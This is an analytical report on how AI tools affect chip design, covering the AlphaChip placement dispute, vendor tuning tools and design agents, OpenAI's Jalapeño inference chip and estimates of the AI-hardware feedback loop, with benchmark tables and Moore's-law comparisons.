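The group tested three designs, each in three manufacturing processes. Simulated annealing produced shorter wires than the pre-trained AlphaChip in seven of the nine cases and a better approximate score in six. AlphaChip had a smaller sum of delays in five cases (the count is six in the paper's text but five in its table). Cadence's tool produced shorter wires than AlphaChip in all nine, by 9% to 34%.

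Only the 12 nm process belongs to a commercial factory. On that process, the other methods compared with AlphaChip as follows:

| Design | Simulated annealing (wire / power) | Cadence's tool (wire / power) | Human expert (wire / power) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane (133 macros) | −11% / −0.7% | −16% / −0.7% | +4% / −1.7% |
| BlackParrot (220 macros) | −13% / −2.2% | −34% / −5.1% | −29% / −4.6% |
| MemPool Group (324 macros) | +2% / −0.6% | −14% / −8.2% | −7% / −5.6% |

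All nine alternative layouts used less power than AlphaChip's. The other methods also needed much less computation. For the 45 nm version of BlackParrot, AlphaChip ran for 64 hours on 8 GPUs and 576 processor threads, while simulated annealing took 11 hours on 80 threads and Cadence's tool took 20 minutes on 8 threads.

The comparison may slightly favor Cadence, because the group synthesized each circuit with Cadence software that started from the Cadence tool's own layout. But that advantage can't explain why simulated annealing did well, because simulated annealing didn't have it.

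The new test also settles some smaller arguments. Google was right that AlphaChip did not depend on a hidden head start, as it did no worse without Synopsys-style starting positions. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that this differs from their earlier finding. AlphaChip needed pre-training to learn anything useful on a large design with 532 macros, but pre-training saved hardly any time on the smaller Ariane. Markov was right about the approximate score. Across 30 layouts, its rank correlation was 0.40 with final wire length, 0.32 with power and below 0.1 with both measures of timing. A correlation of 1 would mean that the score and the measure always agreed on which layout was better.

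It is now fairly clear that the public version of AlphaChip is no better than good older software on public designs. Google has manufactured chips with AlphaChip's layouts, but whether its internal version beats commercial tools on TPU blocks is unresolved, because only Google has those blocks. As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no successful outside reproduction of the *Nature* results. Other researchers have repeated the simulated annealing results from Cheng's group, but the tests of AlphaChip itself still come mainly from one laboratory.

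### What a few percent less wire is worth

Even if Google's figures are right, the improvement is small. Shorter wires save power because the chip has less metal to charge and discharge each time a signal changes, but wires account for only part of a chip's power use. In the 12 nm tests, Cadence's layouts used 0.04% to 0.57% less power for every 1% of wire they saved. If TPU blocks respond similarly, the 6.2% saving in wire on Trillium reduced power in the affected blocks by 0.3% to 3.6%.

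If the whole chip used 3.6% less power and Google used the spare power for more calculations, the chip would do about 3.7% more work, as much as Moore's law would add in five weeks. The savings also don't build up from one generation to the next, because Google compares each layout with what human experts produced for the same chip. The saving rose by 3 percentage points in the 26 months between the tape-outs of TPU v5e and Trillium, while doubling every two years would make transistors 2.1 times as dense over that time.

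Shortening most of a chip's wires doesn't make it faster if the slowest path stays the same, because every signal has to arrive before the next clock tick. In the 12 nm tests, Cadence's layouts for BlackParrot and MemPool had much shorter wires than AlphaChip's, but their slowest signals arrived later.

Macro placement hardly changes a block's area, because engineers fix the block's outline before they place the macros, and the macros stay the same size. Shorter wires can allow the software to use smaller or fewer standard cells, since driving a signal over a short distance takes less circuitry. In the 12 nm tests, however, these cells took up at most 1.5% less area in Cadence's layouts than in AlphaChip's.

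AlphaChip also doesn't change the density of the manufacturing process, since it only decides where the components go. A better layout might allow engineers to choose a smaller outline for the next version of a block, but only by using up empty space. Components fill 68% of the area in the UCSD designs, so a perfect layout with no gaps would raise density by a factor of 1.47, equal to about 13 months of Moore's law. Placement could not raise density any further after that, and real chips need some of the empty space for wiring.

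AlphaChip may be more valuable for the time it saves, but saving a month on one block only gets the chip finished sooner if the rest of the project was waiting for that block. Cadence's tool also takes minutes, so AlphaChip saves a lot of time only when the alternative is weeks of manual work.

### AlphaEvolve and Ricursive

Google has also used AI to edit the circuits themselves. In May 2025, Google DeepMind introduced AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose changes to computer code and automatic tests select the ones that work. AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from the RTL code of a TPU circuit for matrix multiplication. Google's engineers checked the change and adopted it for a future TPU. The benefit to the finished chip was probably negligible, since the synthesis software used later in the process had independently found the same saving, according to Google DeepMind.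 OpenAI has since used its own models to optimize circuits in its Jalapeño chip.

The team behind AlphaChip has founded a company, Ricursive Intelligence, that aims to shorten chip design drastically, so that many more customers can afford custom chips. It also wants to create a loop in which AI designs better chips and those chips train better AI. *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, reports that investors valued the company at $4 billion after its first major funding round.

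Ricursive Intelligence has moved well beyond placement. *Introducing Ripple-65B Preview, a Frontier Open-Weight Model* presents a language model that the company trained from scratch on 12 trillion tokens. It is a general-purpose version of the model that runs Ricursive's chip design platform. Ripple scored 80.5 on TerminalBench 2.1, a test of agentic coding. Ricursive describes the score as a record for an American model with downloadable weights. Skill at agentic coding is useful for writing and checking circuit code, but the test doesn't measure the quality of the resulting chips.

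Huxiu expects companies like Ricursive to take longer to earn money than those that sell design assistants to chipmakers. Chip companies keep most real chip designs private, and they may see Ricursive as a competitor and refuse to share them. Google didn't have this problem with AlphaChip, because it could train the system on its own TPU blocks.

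## Commercial design software: from automated tuning to AI agents

Most chip companies buy their design software from Synopsys, Cadence or Siemens. The first big AI products from these vendors, Synopsys's DSO.ai and Cadence's Cerebrus, adjust the settings of the conventional programs that place components, whereas AlphaChip places components itself. More recently, the vendors have added agents, which are language models that can write circuit code, run the design tools and look for bugs.

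### How automated tuning works

Synthesis and layout programs have settings such as how densely to pack the cells, how many components one clock buffer may drive, and how much effort to spend on relieving congestion. Modern layout tools have more than 10,000 settings, according to Agnesina, Chang and Lim in *VLSI Placement Parameter Optimization using Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In *FIST*, Xie, Fang and colleagues (2020) synthesized a test circuit with different settings and found that its power use varied by a factor of three. Nobody can try every combination, because 20 on/off settings already allow more than a million, and a run on a large design takes hours or days.

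Engineers therefore change a few options, launch some runs, study the results and try again. Cadence (2022) presents Cerebrus as an automated version of this loop. IBM built a similar program, SynTunSys, years before Synopsys launched DSO.ai. Ziegler, Liu and Carloni, in *Scalable Auto-Tuning of Synthesis Parameters for Optimizing High-Performance Processors*, describe how it works:

1. Engineers bundle the roughly 1,000 settings of IBM's tools into a library of about 300 ready-made changes, such as "high effort area reduction".
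2. The program tries a selection of these changes one at a time, with many runs in parallel.
3. It gives each result a cost, which is a weighted sum of timing, power, congestion and other measures. The designers choose the weights.
4. It estimates the cost of untried combinations from the costs of their parts, and runs the most promising ones.
5. It uses the new results to improve its estimates, for example when two changes that help separately turn out to conflict, and starts another round.

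The search usually takes three to five rounds and 100 to 200 runs, with no work from the designers once it starts. DSO.ai and Cerebrus use reinforcement learning to choose what to try next, and Cadence advertises that Cerebrus can reuse what it learned on earlier designs. All three programs can at most find the best layout that the underlying software can produce.

### What the vendors report

By February 2023, according to Synopsys (2023), customers had used DSO.ai for 100 commercial tape-outs. The company published a few results from these projects, and an earlier slide deck, Synopsys (2021), has a case study. Cadence (2021) gave general figures for Cerebrus at its launch, and *Cadence Launches ML‑Driven Cerebrus Tool to Boost Chip Design Productivity by 10×* adds two customers' results. Siemens makes similar claims for its own tuner, Aprisa AI. All the figures below come from the vendors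 or from customers they chose to quote:

| Tool | Customer or case | Reported gain | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSO.ai | STMicroelectronics, an Arm processor core | More than 3× productivity in exploring designs | Not stated |
| DSO.ai | SK hynix, a memory maker | 15% less cell area, 5% smaller die | Not stated |
| DSO.ai | Synopsys case study | 30% less leakage power | An expert's best manual result |
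| Cerebrus | General claim | Up to 10× productivity, up to 20% better PPA | A manual approach |
| Cerebrus | Renesas | Over 10% better performance | Not stated |
| Cerebrus | Samsung Foundry | Over 8% less power on critical blocks | Not stated |
| Aprisa AI | General claim | 10× productivity, 10% better PPA | Conventional workflows |

PPA stands for power, performance and area, so "20% better PPA" could mean several things. The missing baselines are a bigger problem, because a tool can easily beat a layout that an engineer had little time to improve. Even the case study with a clear baseline covers only leakage, the power that transistors waste when they are off. The saving in total power would be smaller.

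SK hynix reduced cell area by 15% but die size by only 5%. If nothing else changed, the cells occupied only about a third of the die. A 5% smaller die is equivalent to a little under two months of Moore's law.

### Tests against engineers

Xie and colleagues, some of them from Nvidia, compared their tuner with experienced designers on two parts of an AI chip made on a 16 nm process. The 13 settings being tuned allowed about 1.4 million combinations. The tuner's best layouts were 1.8% and 1.4% smaller than the best the designers had found by hand, a gain equal to two or three weeks of Moore's law.

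But the tuner had about 200 trials, while the designers had tried 30 combinations. Xie and colleagues argue that 200 manual trials would take too much of an engineer's time and would probably not find anything better, but they didn't test this. Some of the gain may therefore come from extra computing rather than better choices.

The test by Agnesina and colleagues had the opposite imbalance. After training, their program chose settings for a new circuit in a single placement run, and the resulting layout had wires up to 11% shorter than in a human engineer's layout, which took 20 times as many runs. That count excludes the program's training runs. So neither test shows how software and skilled engineers compare when both get the same computing time. A chip company may not care, since computers cost less than engineers, but an equal comparison matters for any claim that AI has better judgment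 than an expert.

IBM's figures are more useful than most because they are averages over many circuits. One round of tuning cut power by 7% on average across more than 200 blocks of the z13, a mainframe processor. An improved version of the tuner cut power by more than 10% across hundreds of blocks on a 14 nm process. The tuner works with estimated wires, so the savings after routing may differ. If a chip can use the saved power for more calculations, these savings are equivalent to between two and a half and four months of Moore's law. IBM has used the tuner on all its server processors for over ten years, so some of the benefit of automated tuning predates DSO.ai.

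### From tuners to agents

A tuner changes settings from a fixed list, while an agent can read a specification, write RTL code, run a simulation, interpret the error messages and decide what to do next.

Synopsys announced Autopilot, its platform for such agents, on September 28, 2026. Downing (2026) reports in *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* that it has seven specialized agents and should become generally available by the end of the year. The announcement, reprinted by Design & Reuse as *Synopsys Powers Autonomous Engineering with a Broad Portfolio of Long-Horizon Agents*, lists tasks including verification, layout, moving analog circuits to a new manufacturing process, and preparing masks for the factory. Synopsys says customers have completed verification up to 50 times as fast and raised productivity by 30%, but again gives no baselines.

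Cadence has announced what it calls a "fully autonomous virtual engineer", according to the Design & Reuse headline *Cadence Unveils Industry’s First Fully Autonomous Virtual Engineer for Chip Design*, and Siemens also sells agents. *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (Downing, 2026) finds that the three vendors mean different things by "autonomous" and that all their agents still depend on older tools. The agents propose code or settings, and those tools simulate the circuit, calculate its timing and check the layout against the factory's rules.

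The startup Cognichip goes further with Artificial Chip Intelligence, a set of models it launched in September 2026 and trained specifically for chip design, partly on synthetic examples. Cognichip's chief product officer, Stelios Diamantidis, formerly of Synopsys, says in Tom's Hardware's *Cognichip reveals how its new AI-assisted program can slash chip design times* that the system writes the specification and the RTL code, estimates power and speed, fixes bugs and verifies its own work, so that designers don't have to.

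If a model that verifies its own design misunderstands the specification, it may write a faulty circuit and a test that the circuit passes. *AIChipBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents design an accelerator for language models, therefore accepts a design only if it passes tests that the agent has never seen. *QiMeng* (2025), a project on automated processor design, argues that the accuracy required in chip verification conflicts with the probabilistic way language models work. It cites a requirement of 99.9999999999% accuracy in functional verification for Intel's Pentium 4.

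### How agents perform outside the vendors' demonstrations

*OpenLayout* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on commercial layout software from Cadence and Synopsys, using TSMC's 28 nm process. The models had to write commands for individual steps, such as defining the power grid. No model got more than 21% of the layout tasks right on the first attempt. The failures were often due to small errors in syntax or parameters.

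Li and colleagues then built a team of agents with written guidance from experienced engineers, including sample scripts and advice on common failures. The success rate of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 19% to about 60% when it could look things up in software manuals and design guides, and to between 80% and 84% with the agent team. Much of the improvement in this test came from human expertise, though newer models may need less help.

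The agents also laid out ten complete circuits. Six met their timing targets with no violations of the factory's design rules. One very small circuit was slightly too slow, and the three largest had 19, 85 and 125 violations, which engineers would have to fix before tape-out. The largest circuit had 1.5 million cells, while a single block of a Google TPU has several million.

In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation*, Itoh and Kadomoto (2026) of the University of Tokyo used agents to turn a very simple processor into one that can start three instructions per clock cycle and run them out of order. A human set the goals, suggested major features and approved the work, while the agents did the detailed design, coding and testing. The processor runs on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture.

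Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026), in *Design Conductor*, gave their agent more independence. Their company, Verkor, sells the technology, so the test was not independent. The agent took a 219-word list of requirements and produced a finished layout for a small processor, VerCore, in 12 hours. It used ASAP7, an academic model of a 7 nm process, and Verkor has not reported a manufactured chip.

Both teams measured speed with CoreMark, a standard test for small processors:

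| Processor | Technology | Size | Clock speed | CoreMark score | Score per MHz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo processor | FPGA | 30,344 lookup tables | 130 MHz | 731 | 5.61 |
| NaxRiscv, an open-source processor | FPGA | about 13,300 lookup tables | 155 MHz | about 778 | 5.02 |
| VerCore | ASAP7, 7 nm (layout only) | 0.0028 mm² without cache | 1,480 MHz | 3,261 | 2.2 |
| Intel Celeron SU2300 | Commercial chip | – | 1,200 MHz | roughly the same as VerCore | about 2.7 |

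(Lookup tables are the basic logic units of an FPGA.)

Itoh and Kadomoto emphasize that their processor does 12% more work per clock cycle than NaxRiscv. But its clock is slower, so by these figures it is about 6% slower overall. It also uses more than twice as much logic. The speed comparison is somewhat unfair to it because the NaxRiscv result comes from a faster grade of FPGA. On another set of tests, the Tokyo processor is 76% faster per clock cycle than Arm's Cortex-M4, a common commercial design for microcontrollers.

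VerCore matches the performance of an Intel Celeron laptop processor that Krishna and colleagues date to 2011. That is impressive for 12 hours of work, although the Celeron does more per clock cycle and Intel made it on a much older process. VerCore is also about 290,000 times smaller in area than Nvidia's H100, not counting the cache that VerCore would need.

Both projects depended on outside checks. VerCore's agent compared its circuit with Spike, an established simulator, and corrected its mistakes when test programs gave different results on the two. The agent sometimes treated circuit code like ordinary software, and once concluded that fewer lines of code would shorten a signal path. Timing reports from conventional tools exposed such errors. Krishna and colleagues still consider experienced human architects essential.

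In Tokyo, one proposed change made the processor faster in a test of 10 repetitions but 10% slower over 8,000. From the 238th repetition on, the processor got stuck in a state where it waited unnecessarily. Running the design on an FPGA exposed the problem in under half an hour, while a full simulation took almost four hours. The agents then traced the cause and fixed it.

### Engineers' hours, schedules and better chips

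The best-supported benefit is saving engineers' time. IBM's tuner works without supervision, and VerCore needed little human input once it had the requirements. It is much less clear how much time companies save overall. In its slides, Synopsys compares more than 100 engineer-months of manual exploration with a few days of automatic search, but in its 2026 announcement it reports a productivity gain of only 30%. The larger savings are probably for single tasks.

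For the same reason, a faster step does not shorten the whole schedule by as much. Krishna and colleagues note that verification often accounts for more than half of a chip's development cost. Suppose it also takes half the time and an agent makes it 50 times as fast. The project then takes

0.5 + 0.5/50 = 0.51

of its former time, so it is only about twice as fast. Engineers call this Amdahl's law.

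Krishna and colleagues nevertheless expect agents to cut the time to tape-out for the most complex chips from 18–36 months to 3–6 months. If they are right and chip speed keeps doubling every two years, these chips would arrive 15 to 30 months sooner, and the best chip at any given time would be 1.5 to 2.4 times as fast as it would otherwise be. This one-off gain would be large for a design tool, but training compute grows that much in three to seven months.

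Published tests support improvements of a few percent in chip area and perhaps 10% in power. These gains are valuable to a company selling millions of chips, but they are far smaller than the industry has suggested. Diamantidis (2022), in *AI Chip Design Enables Breakthroughs for Chip Makers*, called it "conceivable" that AI would help deliver the next thousandfold gain in computing performance. The highest power saving Synopsys reported a year later was 25%, which would let a chip with a fixed power budget do 1.33 times as much work. A thousandfold gain would take about 24 successive improvements of that size.

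### Why productivity could still matter

A better argument from the industry than these percentages is that a new node is useful only if engineers can design something with its transistors. If the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years and each engineer can handle only as many as before, a team of 300 has to grow to 9,600 within ten years. No company could hire at that rate for long, so progress requires better tools even if they don't improve any single chip. Synopsys still makes this case, and SiliconANGLE's *Chip design complexity drives Synopsys* (2026) reports that growing complexity is driving the company's work on agents.

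The argument is right about the past, when logic synthesis made much larger chips practical, but it explains recent growth less well. Between TSMC's N5 and N2 nodes, the density of a mixed chip rose only about 8% a year, so designers needed much smaller productivity gains than before to keep up. AI chips also contain many copies of the same circuits, which engineers only have to design once. Nvidia already fills nearly the largest die a factory can print, so a shortage of design effort does not seem to leave much of that silicon empty.

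Cheaper design might make more difference to the variety of chips. Krishna and colleagues put the cost of bringing a leading-edge design to market at well over $400 million, too much for products that sell in small numbers. If agents cut that cost substantially, more companies could afford chips for their own workloads, and engineers could try more architectures before choosing one. Most of the gain in Nvidia's GPUs came from shorter number formats and more complex instructions, so more experiments with architecture could plausibly produce faster AI chips even with no change in transistor density.

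## OpenAI's Jalapeño: a chip designed with the help of its own models

In June 2026, OpenAI and the chip company Broadcom unveiled Jalapeño, a large inference chip that OpenAI designed for its own workloads. OpenAI (2026) reported that the project had gone from initial design to tape-out in nine months, which it believed was a record for an advanced chip of this kind. It gave part of the credit to its own models, which had sped up some of the design work. Greg Brockman told CNBC that the extent of the speedup "was very surprising to us", according to All About Circuits. Futurum Group asked in the headline of *Jalapeño in Nine Months* whether AI had just broken chip design timelines.

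### Nine months or sixteen

Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), who visited OpenAI's lab in August, give a longer schedule in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, a report for SemiAnalysis. They date the start of design work to mid-2024, when the company was still hiring the team. The chip taped out about 16 months later, in November 2025.

Both figures may be right. Nine months before November 2025 is February 2025, so the first seven months may have gone into hiring and deciding what the chip should do. OpenAI's announcement doesn't define "initial design". In *Inside OpenAI's First Chip*, Lorica (2026) interviews OpenAI's head of hardware, Richard Ho, and mentions having heard figures of nine, 16 and 19 months. The introduction credits AI only with helping to compress "parts of the development cycle" to nine months.

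Estimates of the usual schedule also have different starting points:

| Schedule | From | To | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jalapeño, according to OpenAI | Initial design | Tape-out | 9 |
| Jalapeño, according to Shan and colleagues | First hiring | Tape-out | about 16 |
| Usual, according to Tom's Hardware | Design from scratch | Finished design | 18–24 |
| Usual, according to HotHardware | Concept | Tape-out | 24–36 |
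| Usual, according to *Defying Moore* | RTL code | First tests of the manufactured chip | about 18 |

The third row comes from Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* and the fourth from HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip*. HotHardware compares its estimate of two to three years with OpenAI's nine months, but that estimate counts from the initial concept, so 16 months is the fairer comparison. On that basis, OpenAI saved 2 to 20 months, depending on the estimate used.

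The estimate in *Defying Moore* makes Jalapeño look less unusual. According to Shan and colleagues, OpenAI had been testing manufactured chips for three months by late August 2026, so the first ones arrived around May. If engineers began writing RTL code in February 2025, it took them about 15 months to get the first chips, compared with the typical 18. Roach (2026) reports in *This is how AI should be used* that OpenAI cut typical timelines in half, but that is true of only some of these comparisons.

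### Other reasons for the speed

Shan and colleagues see the schedule as proof that AI speeds up chip design. But they also mention that OpenAI spent a lot of money, made pragmatic decisions and had an excellent team, and any of these could shorten a project.

Broadcom probably helped a great deal. According to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026), OpenAI did the core design, while Broadcom contributed networking technology and its knowledge of turning a design into a manufacturable chip. Tom's Hardware points out that Broadcom reuses much of its logic from one customer's chip to the next, which lets it deliver new designs faster than other companies. Reusing tested circuits leaves less to design and verify.

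The chip's structure may also have saved time. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* describes 64 core slices, each with its own slice of memory. Engineers can design and check one slice, then copy it, although they still have to test how the slices work together. OpenAI also had no earlier chips or old software to stay compatible with.

AI did help with verification, where there is the most time to save. SemiAnalysis' *The EDA Primer From RTL to Silicon* estimates that verification takes up to 70% of the effort in a project. OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) says that AI shortened the cycles of design, measurement and verification, but not by how much. In his earlier interview, Brockman said that AI had taken weeks off the schedule. If so, AI accounts for only a small part of the gap between 16 months and the two or three years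 that HotHardware considers normal.

Separating the causes would require a similar project that OpenAI and Broadcom did without the models, and there isn't one. AI clearly saved some time, but the nine-month figure doesn't measure how much.

### What a 10% smaller circuit is worth

OpenAI told Shan and colleagues that AI had reduced the area of the chip's matrix engine, which multiplies matrices, by 10%, and the area of the SIMD units by 8%. SIMD units apply one instruction to many numbers at once and handle most of the remaining arithmetic. The new versions were also faster and used less power than the team's initial ones, but OpenAI did not specify the test conditions.

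A circuit that shrinks by 10% needs 0.9 times its old area, so 1 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 1.11 times as much of it fits in the same space. With a doubling every two years, the equivalent amount of time is

24 × log₂(1.11) ≈ 3.6 months

For the SIMD units the factor is 1 ÷ 0.92 ≈ 1.09, or 2.9 months.

The gain for the whole chip is smaller, because memory interfaces, caches and wiring take up space too. If the matrix engine occupies 30% of the die and the SIMD units 10%, the two savings free 3.8% of the die, a one-time gain equal to about 1.3 months of Moore's law.

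The saving is much more impressive when compared with progress in manufacturing. TSMC's logic became only about 10% denser each year between N3E and N2, so a 10% smaller matrix engine matches 13 months of progress at that pace. The reduction is also several times larger than the savings of less than 2% that Xie and colleagues measured against experienced designers.

However, OpenAI compared the improved circuits with its own first versions, which engineers normally improve before tape-out anyway. Given enough time, engineers might have achieved some of the 10% without AI. OpenAI's claim that AI let it fit in more computing power "on schedule" is consistent with this, since it suggests that without AI the chip would have been later or less refined.

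### Jalapeño against Nvidia's Rubin

If AI-assisted design gave OpenAI a large advantage, Jalapeño should do more with its silicon than a competitor's chip from the same factory. Nvidia's Rubin is a good comparison because its compute dies are about the same size and use the same TSMC process, N3P. Shan and colleagues give these figures:

| | Jalapeño | Rubin, per compute die |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed, 4-bit numbers | 13.4 petaflop/s | 17.5 petaflop/s |
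| Power rating | 700 W | 900–1,150 W |
| Peak speed per watt | 19.1 teraflop/s | 15.2–19.4 teraflop/s |
| Tape-out | November 2025 | October 2025 |

(A teraflop/s is a thousandth of a petaflop/s. The third row follows from the two above it.)

Jalapeño has 77% of Rubin's peak speed on about the same amount of silicon. Its performance per watt is 26% higher than Rubin's at Rubin's highest power setting and about equal at the lowest. Without the 10% area saving, matrix engines in the same space would have peaked at about 12.1 petaflop/s. If OpenAI used all the space it saved for more matrix engines, AI closed roughly a quarter of the gap in peak speed between Jalapeño and Rubin.

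This is a very good result for a first chip, but it doesn't suggest that OpenAI's models found a way to get far more arithmetic out of a given process. It also isn't a clean test of chip design with AI against design without it, because Nvidia uses AI tools too, such as its reinforcement learning programs for cell layouts and arithmetic circuits. Nvidia designed Rubin for both training and inference, so some of Rubin's silicon probably serves purposes that Jalapeño doesn't have.

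OpenAI concentrated on moving less data. During inference, a chip generates a response one token at a time and must read much of the model from memory for each token, so memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed. Jalapeño uses HBM4, the newest generation of high-bandwidth memory, which sits in stacks beside the compute die and delivers 15.4 terabytes per second. Each core slice reads mainly from its own part of this memory, so data travels a shorter distance and through fewer steps than on a GPU. A separate network carries the results that the slices need to share.

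Shan and colleagues attribute large power savings and performance gains to the simplified memory system and network. TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño* also looks to such architectural decisions to explain the chip's efficiency. Human engineers chose the architecture, as far as OpenAI's account shows, and memory manufacturers supplied the HBM4.

### The benchmark results

In August, OpenAI published results from InferenceX, a public benchmark by SemiAnalysis. It ran three models that anyone can download and compared Jalapeño with systems from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, the GB200 and the GB300:

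| Model | Compared with | Peak tokens per second per kilowatt (Jalapeño / Nvidia) | Time to complete a response (Jalapeño / Nvidia) | Fastest speed for one user, tokens per second (Jalapeño / Nvidia) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | GB200 | 85,448 / 44,960 | 1.03 s / 1.80 s | 1,459 / 535 |
| DeepSeek R1 | GB300 | 19,641 / 11,781 | 1.65 s / 5.99 s | 700 / 169 |
| Kimi K2.5 | GB300 | 18,195 / 11,862 | 1.56 s / 5.31 s | 694 / 182 |

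At peak throughput, Jalapeño did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as the Nvidia system. OpenAI also reports advantages of 54 to 104 times, but only at the fastest speed the Nvidia system can offer a single user. A GPU is very inefficient at that speed because it serves hardly anyone else at the same time. Jalapeño can go faster, so it can still serve many users at once at that speed.

SemiAnalysis watched the benchmark runs in the lab and checked that the chip's answers to a set of math problems were about as accurate as those from Nvidia's chips. But OpenAI supplied all the numbers, and its engineers took part in the tests. Each test used one long prompt and one shorter response. Shan and colleagues consider this much easier to tune for than the long exchanges that AI agents produce, and there are no Jalapeño results for those exchanges yet. The three models are also smaller or older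 than the best open models that Nvidia and AMD have tested.

OpenAI's way of measuring power could also affect the comparison. It divided throughput by each chip's official power rating, 700 watts for Jalapeño and 1,200 or 1,400 for Nvidia's chips, which leaves out the power used by the rest of the system. A full Jalapeño installation of 128 chips draws about 160 kilowatts, or 1,250 watts per chip. Shan and colleagues used the power of the whole site instead, and Jalapeño still had higher throughput per watt.

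Their more serious objection is that Jalapeño should be compared with Rubin rather than Blackwell, which uses an older kind of memory and reached customers long before Jalapeño will. Rubin has HBM4 and was already shipping in August, and a Rubin system does 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as the GB200 did at a similar stage. Jalapeño still produced more tokens per megawatt than Rubin did in its best public results, but only about the same number per dollar. Part of the cost saving comes from paying Broadcom's profit margin instead of Nvidia's higher one.

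On the other hand, Jalapeño achieved this without speculative decoding, which the Rubin results include. In this technique, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together, which cuts the cost per token by a factor of about 3 to 5. The tests also used the first version of the chip, A0. The revised version, B0, should do about 25% more work per watt, and the 13.4 petaflop/s in the comparison with Rubin is B0's peak speed. Jalapeño may therefore end up well ahead of today's Rubin results, although Nvidia's software for Rubin is still immature too.

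The area savings explain little of the lead over Blackwell. Even on the generous assumption that a 10% smaller matrix engine made the entire chip 1.11 times as efficient, the savings would account for only 16% to 26% of the advantage at peak throughput on a logarithmic scale. The rest must come from newer memory, a newer manufacturing process, the architecture and the software.

### AI as the chip's programmer

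AI's largest measured contribution came after the tape-out. Every chip needs kernels, programs that carry out a model's basic operations, and fast ones are hard to write. Some of Jalapeño's run to about 3,000 lines. OpenAI reports that for selected parts of GPT-OSS, AI-written kernels ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as those written by human experts. Its engineers also used Codex, the company's coding agent, and within two months had the three benchmark models running well, although none was in the chip's original plan.

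A 1.5-fold to 1.8-fold speedup equals 14 to 20 months of progress at a rate of doubling every two years, far more than the area savings provide. The speedup applies only to the selected parts, so the gain for a whole model is smaller. It also comes from software, and OpenAI could use the same models to write faster kernels for Nvidia's chips.

AI-written software may still affect which chips companies build. Jalapeño's cores have to fetch data before they need it, and Shan and colleagues say this is harder to predict and reason about than the approach on most AI chips. They think OpenAI could accept the difficulty because Codex does the tedious work of finding the best kernel for each case. Nvidia's long lead in software has been one of the main obstacles for its competitors, and a company that can produce good kernels in weeks has less reason to stay with Nvidia. Writing kernels seems a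 more promising way for AI to improve hardware than shrinking circuits by a few percent, because it makes unusual architectures practical.

### Better models, better chips, better models

OpenAI describes Jalapeño as part of a "flywheel". Better infrastructure makes computing more efficient, which allows better models. These lead to better products and more revenue, which pays for the next generation of infrastructure. Most of this commercial cycle would work with chips designed entirely by people. OpenAI also claims that the models its customers use are helping to improve the hardware for future models, and this is the part that depends on AI.

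Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill studied this kind of feedback in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an analysis for the research group Forethought. They distinguish three loops, in which AI improves AI software, chip technology, or chip production. They argue that software and chip technology together could produce accelerating progress even if software alone could not, but that the acceleration would start more gradually than with software alone.

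The case for such a loop is stronger now than when OpenAI designed Jalapeño. The chip went to the factory in November 2025, so only models from that year or earlier could have helped with the original design. OpenAI's current models are much more capable, and the company is already using them to program the chip. A second generation is well into development, and a third is at an earlier stage. If 2025 models could shrink a matrix engine by 10%, 2026 models may be able to do considerably more, perhaps by proposing better architectures instead of better circuits.

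But a better design has to pass through a factory before it can help anyone train a better model. Jalapeño's schedule shows how long this takes:

| Stage | Dates | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring and design | mid-2024 to November 2025 | 16 months |
| Manufacture of the first chips | November 2025 to May 2026 | 6 months |
| Testing, revision and first deployment | May to December 2026 (planned) | 7 months |
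| Increase to high volume | 2027 (planned) | 12 months |

OpenAI plans to have a limited number of systems in place by the end of 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance*. Shan and colleagues expect most of the output to come at the end of 2027. The next target is 100 megawatts, enough for about 80,000 chips at 1,250 watts each. When most of the chips are running, the models that helped design them will be at least two years old.

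The whole process takes about three and a half years, or 42 months, of which design is 16. If AI cut the design time in half, the total would fall by only 19%, to 34 months. If one turn of the loop takes T months and AI makes each new chip g times as good, the yearly gain from the loop is

g^(12/T)

With the most generous reading of the area savings, g is 1.11, or 3% a year over 42 months. Even if design took no time, the gain would be only 5% a year. For AI alone to match Moore's law over 42 months, it would have to make each generation 2^(42/24) ≈ 3.4 times as good.

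Companies can work on several generations of chips at once, as OpenAI is doing, so new chips can arrive more often than every 42 months. If a new chip came out every year, AI could add 11% a year, but it would have to find a new 11% gain each time. Overlapping the generations also doesn't shorten the wait between a better model and a large supply of the chips it helped design.

Growing complexity also offsets some of the gains. SemiAnalysis estimates in its primer that chip complexity grows about 50% a year and designers' productivity about 20%, so the effort needed to design a new chip rises about 25% a year (1.5 ÷ 1.2 = 1.25). If AI halved that effort once, rising complexity would cancel the saving in about three years.

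### A chip that does not train models

Jalapeño runs models but does not train them, so it has so far contributed nothing directly to the growth in training compute. OpenAI still depends heavily on Nvidia for training, as Axios notes, and plans to keep buying chips from Nvidia and others for both training and running models. Jalapeño's speed depends on 4-bit numbers, which Tom's Hardware thinks may not be accurate enough for training. With 8-bit numbers, its peak speed is 3.4 petaflop/s, only about 1.7 times that of Nvidia's H100 from 2022.

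Jalapeño could contribute to training indirectly. Reinforcement learning requires a model to make many attempts at each problem, and Jalapeño could generate those attempts because doing so is inference. It could also take over serving users and leave more power for training elsewhere, which matters because Shan and colleagues consider electricity, rather than money, to be OpenAI's current limit.

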